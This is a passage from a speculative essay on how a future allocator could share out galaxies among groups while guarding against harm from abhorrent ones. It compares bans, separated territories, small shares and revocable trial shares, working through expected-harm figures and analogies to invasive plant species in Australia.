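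If losses add up, the two kinds of ban are about equally good. Under a limit on total risk, only a ban that stops groups completely is sure to help, because 1% of an astronomical harm may still be grave.

Suppose each acceptable claimant loses 1% of *B* under the rules. For the 990,000 acceptable claimants in the earlier example, the total loss is 9,900*B*, compared with 990,000*B* from refusing them all.

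A ban covers only the harms that were foreseen when it was written, and a majority might use it to outlaw what a minority values. Enforcement is a greater problem. A body that can stop torment in any galaxy must be able to enter any territory and overpower any group, so it has much the same power as judges who kept everything for themselves. If that body has a 1% chance of becoming abhorrent, the ban replaces many separate risks with a single 1% risk of abhorrent total control. Forethought also doubts that a legal system against threats would be stable, and the same doubt applies to a system that prevented torment everywhere.

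Enforcement can also fail everywhere at once. If one system polices 10,000 groups and collapses, every abhorrent group among them is free to act. Dividing power among several enforcers would help, but they might disagree about when to intervene, or fight each other.

### Keeping territories apart

Some of the worst outcomes require one group to harm others outside its share. If groups can't reach each other, losses become additive. If *L* is 1,000*B*, the millionth claimant then faces the same 0.1% threshold as the first, rather than a threshold of one in a million or less.

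The Invasive Species Council proposed that a permitted list within Australia restrict the sale and movement of unlisted plants but not their possession. A landholder could keep an unlisted plant in the garden unless the law specifically prohibited it. An allocator could likewise let a group live as it pleased in its own territory but forbid it to send out probes, weapons or seeds of life.

But boundaries between territories can fail. About 97% of Australia's exotic plant species are in cultivation, yet the Department of Agriculture says that 70% of the introduced species now established there are escaped garden plants. A single self-copying probe sent out by one group might undo the separation. Empty space between territories would make escape harder, but it would leave resources unused. If a tenth of all galaxies served as buffers, a tenth of the value possible on a linear view would be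 lost.

Separation also does not help victims inside an abhorrent group's territory, and it keeps out anyone who might rescue them. It therefore suits an allocator concerned about war or conquest better than one concerned about torment.

### Small shares

Many claimants may need very little. Forethought argues that giving a small fraction of all resources to easily satisfied views could achieve a near-best future by the standards of many of them. A million such groups with a galaxy each would use 0.005% of the reachable galaxies. Excluding them would free up almost no resources while depriving them of nearly everything they could hope for.

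Small shares also limit the harm from a mistake if harm is proportional to the share. Suppose a claimant asks for a galaxy and *L* is 1,000*B*. If a hundred-thousandth of a galaxy would provide 99% of the benefit, giving the claimant only that much reduces *L* to 0.01*B*. The highest acceptable chance of a mistake rises from 0.1% to 99%, so the allocator should include almost anyone.

This reasoning fails if a small share is enough to cause the worst harm. An allocator concerned about any torment on the scale of Earth's history cannot treat even a single star system as safe. Small shares also offer little to groups whose values are linear in resources.

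It may also be hard to tell which groups are easily satisfied. Forethought notes that some people who would settle for modest goods now might want further goods in direct proportion to their resources once they were very rich. A bargain that satisfied them early might not satisfy them later. Groups would also have a reason to exaggerate their needs if the allocator gave larger shares to those who were harder to satisfy.

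### Shares that the allocator can take back

The allocator could make shares temporary, or increase them in stages as it learned more, so that it could correct its decisions instead of making a single final one. It would withhold for longest the powers whose misuse, like a wrongful execution, nobody could undo. MacAskill lists explicitly temporary commitments, along with preventing autocracy, among the ways to keep options open.

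Suppose that *L* is 1,000*B* for a permanent galaxy and that harm is proportional to the share. The allocator first gives each claimant 1% of a galaxy. During this stage, it detects and removes 90% of abhorrent groups, but it also removes 5% of acceptable ones. Each remaining group then gets a whole galaxy. An abhorrent group does 10*B* of harm in the first stage and, with a 10% chance of escaping detection, another 990*B* later. Its expected harm is 109*B*, so the threshold rises from 0.1% to about 0.9%.

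Adding a middle stage at 10% of a galaxy, with another independent review of the same quality, would cut the expected harm to 28*B* and raise the threshold to about 3%. But if the groups that escaped the first review are patient imitators who would also escape the second, expected harm stays at 109*B*, and the middle stage only exposes acceptable groups to another chance of wrongful removal.

Giving a group a small share as a trial can itself be dangerous. The National Academies' chapter *Evaluating Predictive Systems* recommends studying a potentially invasive plant in many environments, but warns that the experimental plants could escape and start an invasion. If a group can do the worst harm with 1% of a galaxy, a trial of that size is as dangerous as full inclusion. Removing the group afterwards may also fail. Lodge told O'Donnell that invasive species are nearly impossible to eradicate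 once they are established, and a group that saw its removal coming would defend itself.

Repeated reviews also increase the chance that an acceptable group wrongly loses its share. Suppose the allocator reviews each group's share every million years for 150 billion years, and each review has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of wrongly ending an acceptable group's share. After 150,000 reviews, only about 22% of acceptable groups would still have their shares. To keep the chance of wrongful removal below 1% over the whole period, each review would need an error rate below about 1 in 15 million. The allocator could reduce the damage by letting removed groups appeal, but abhorrent groups would appeal too.

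Distance limits all of these methods. News from a galaxy a billion light years away takes at least a billion years to arrive, and the response takes at least another billion. Roughly nine-tenths of reachable galaxies are too far for central reviews, so the allocator would have to give permanent shares there or send enforcers with the settlers. Those enforcers would act without supervision for billions of years, so the allocator would need to be as sure of their values as of the claimants'.
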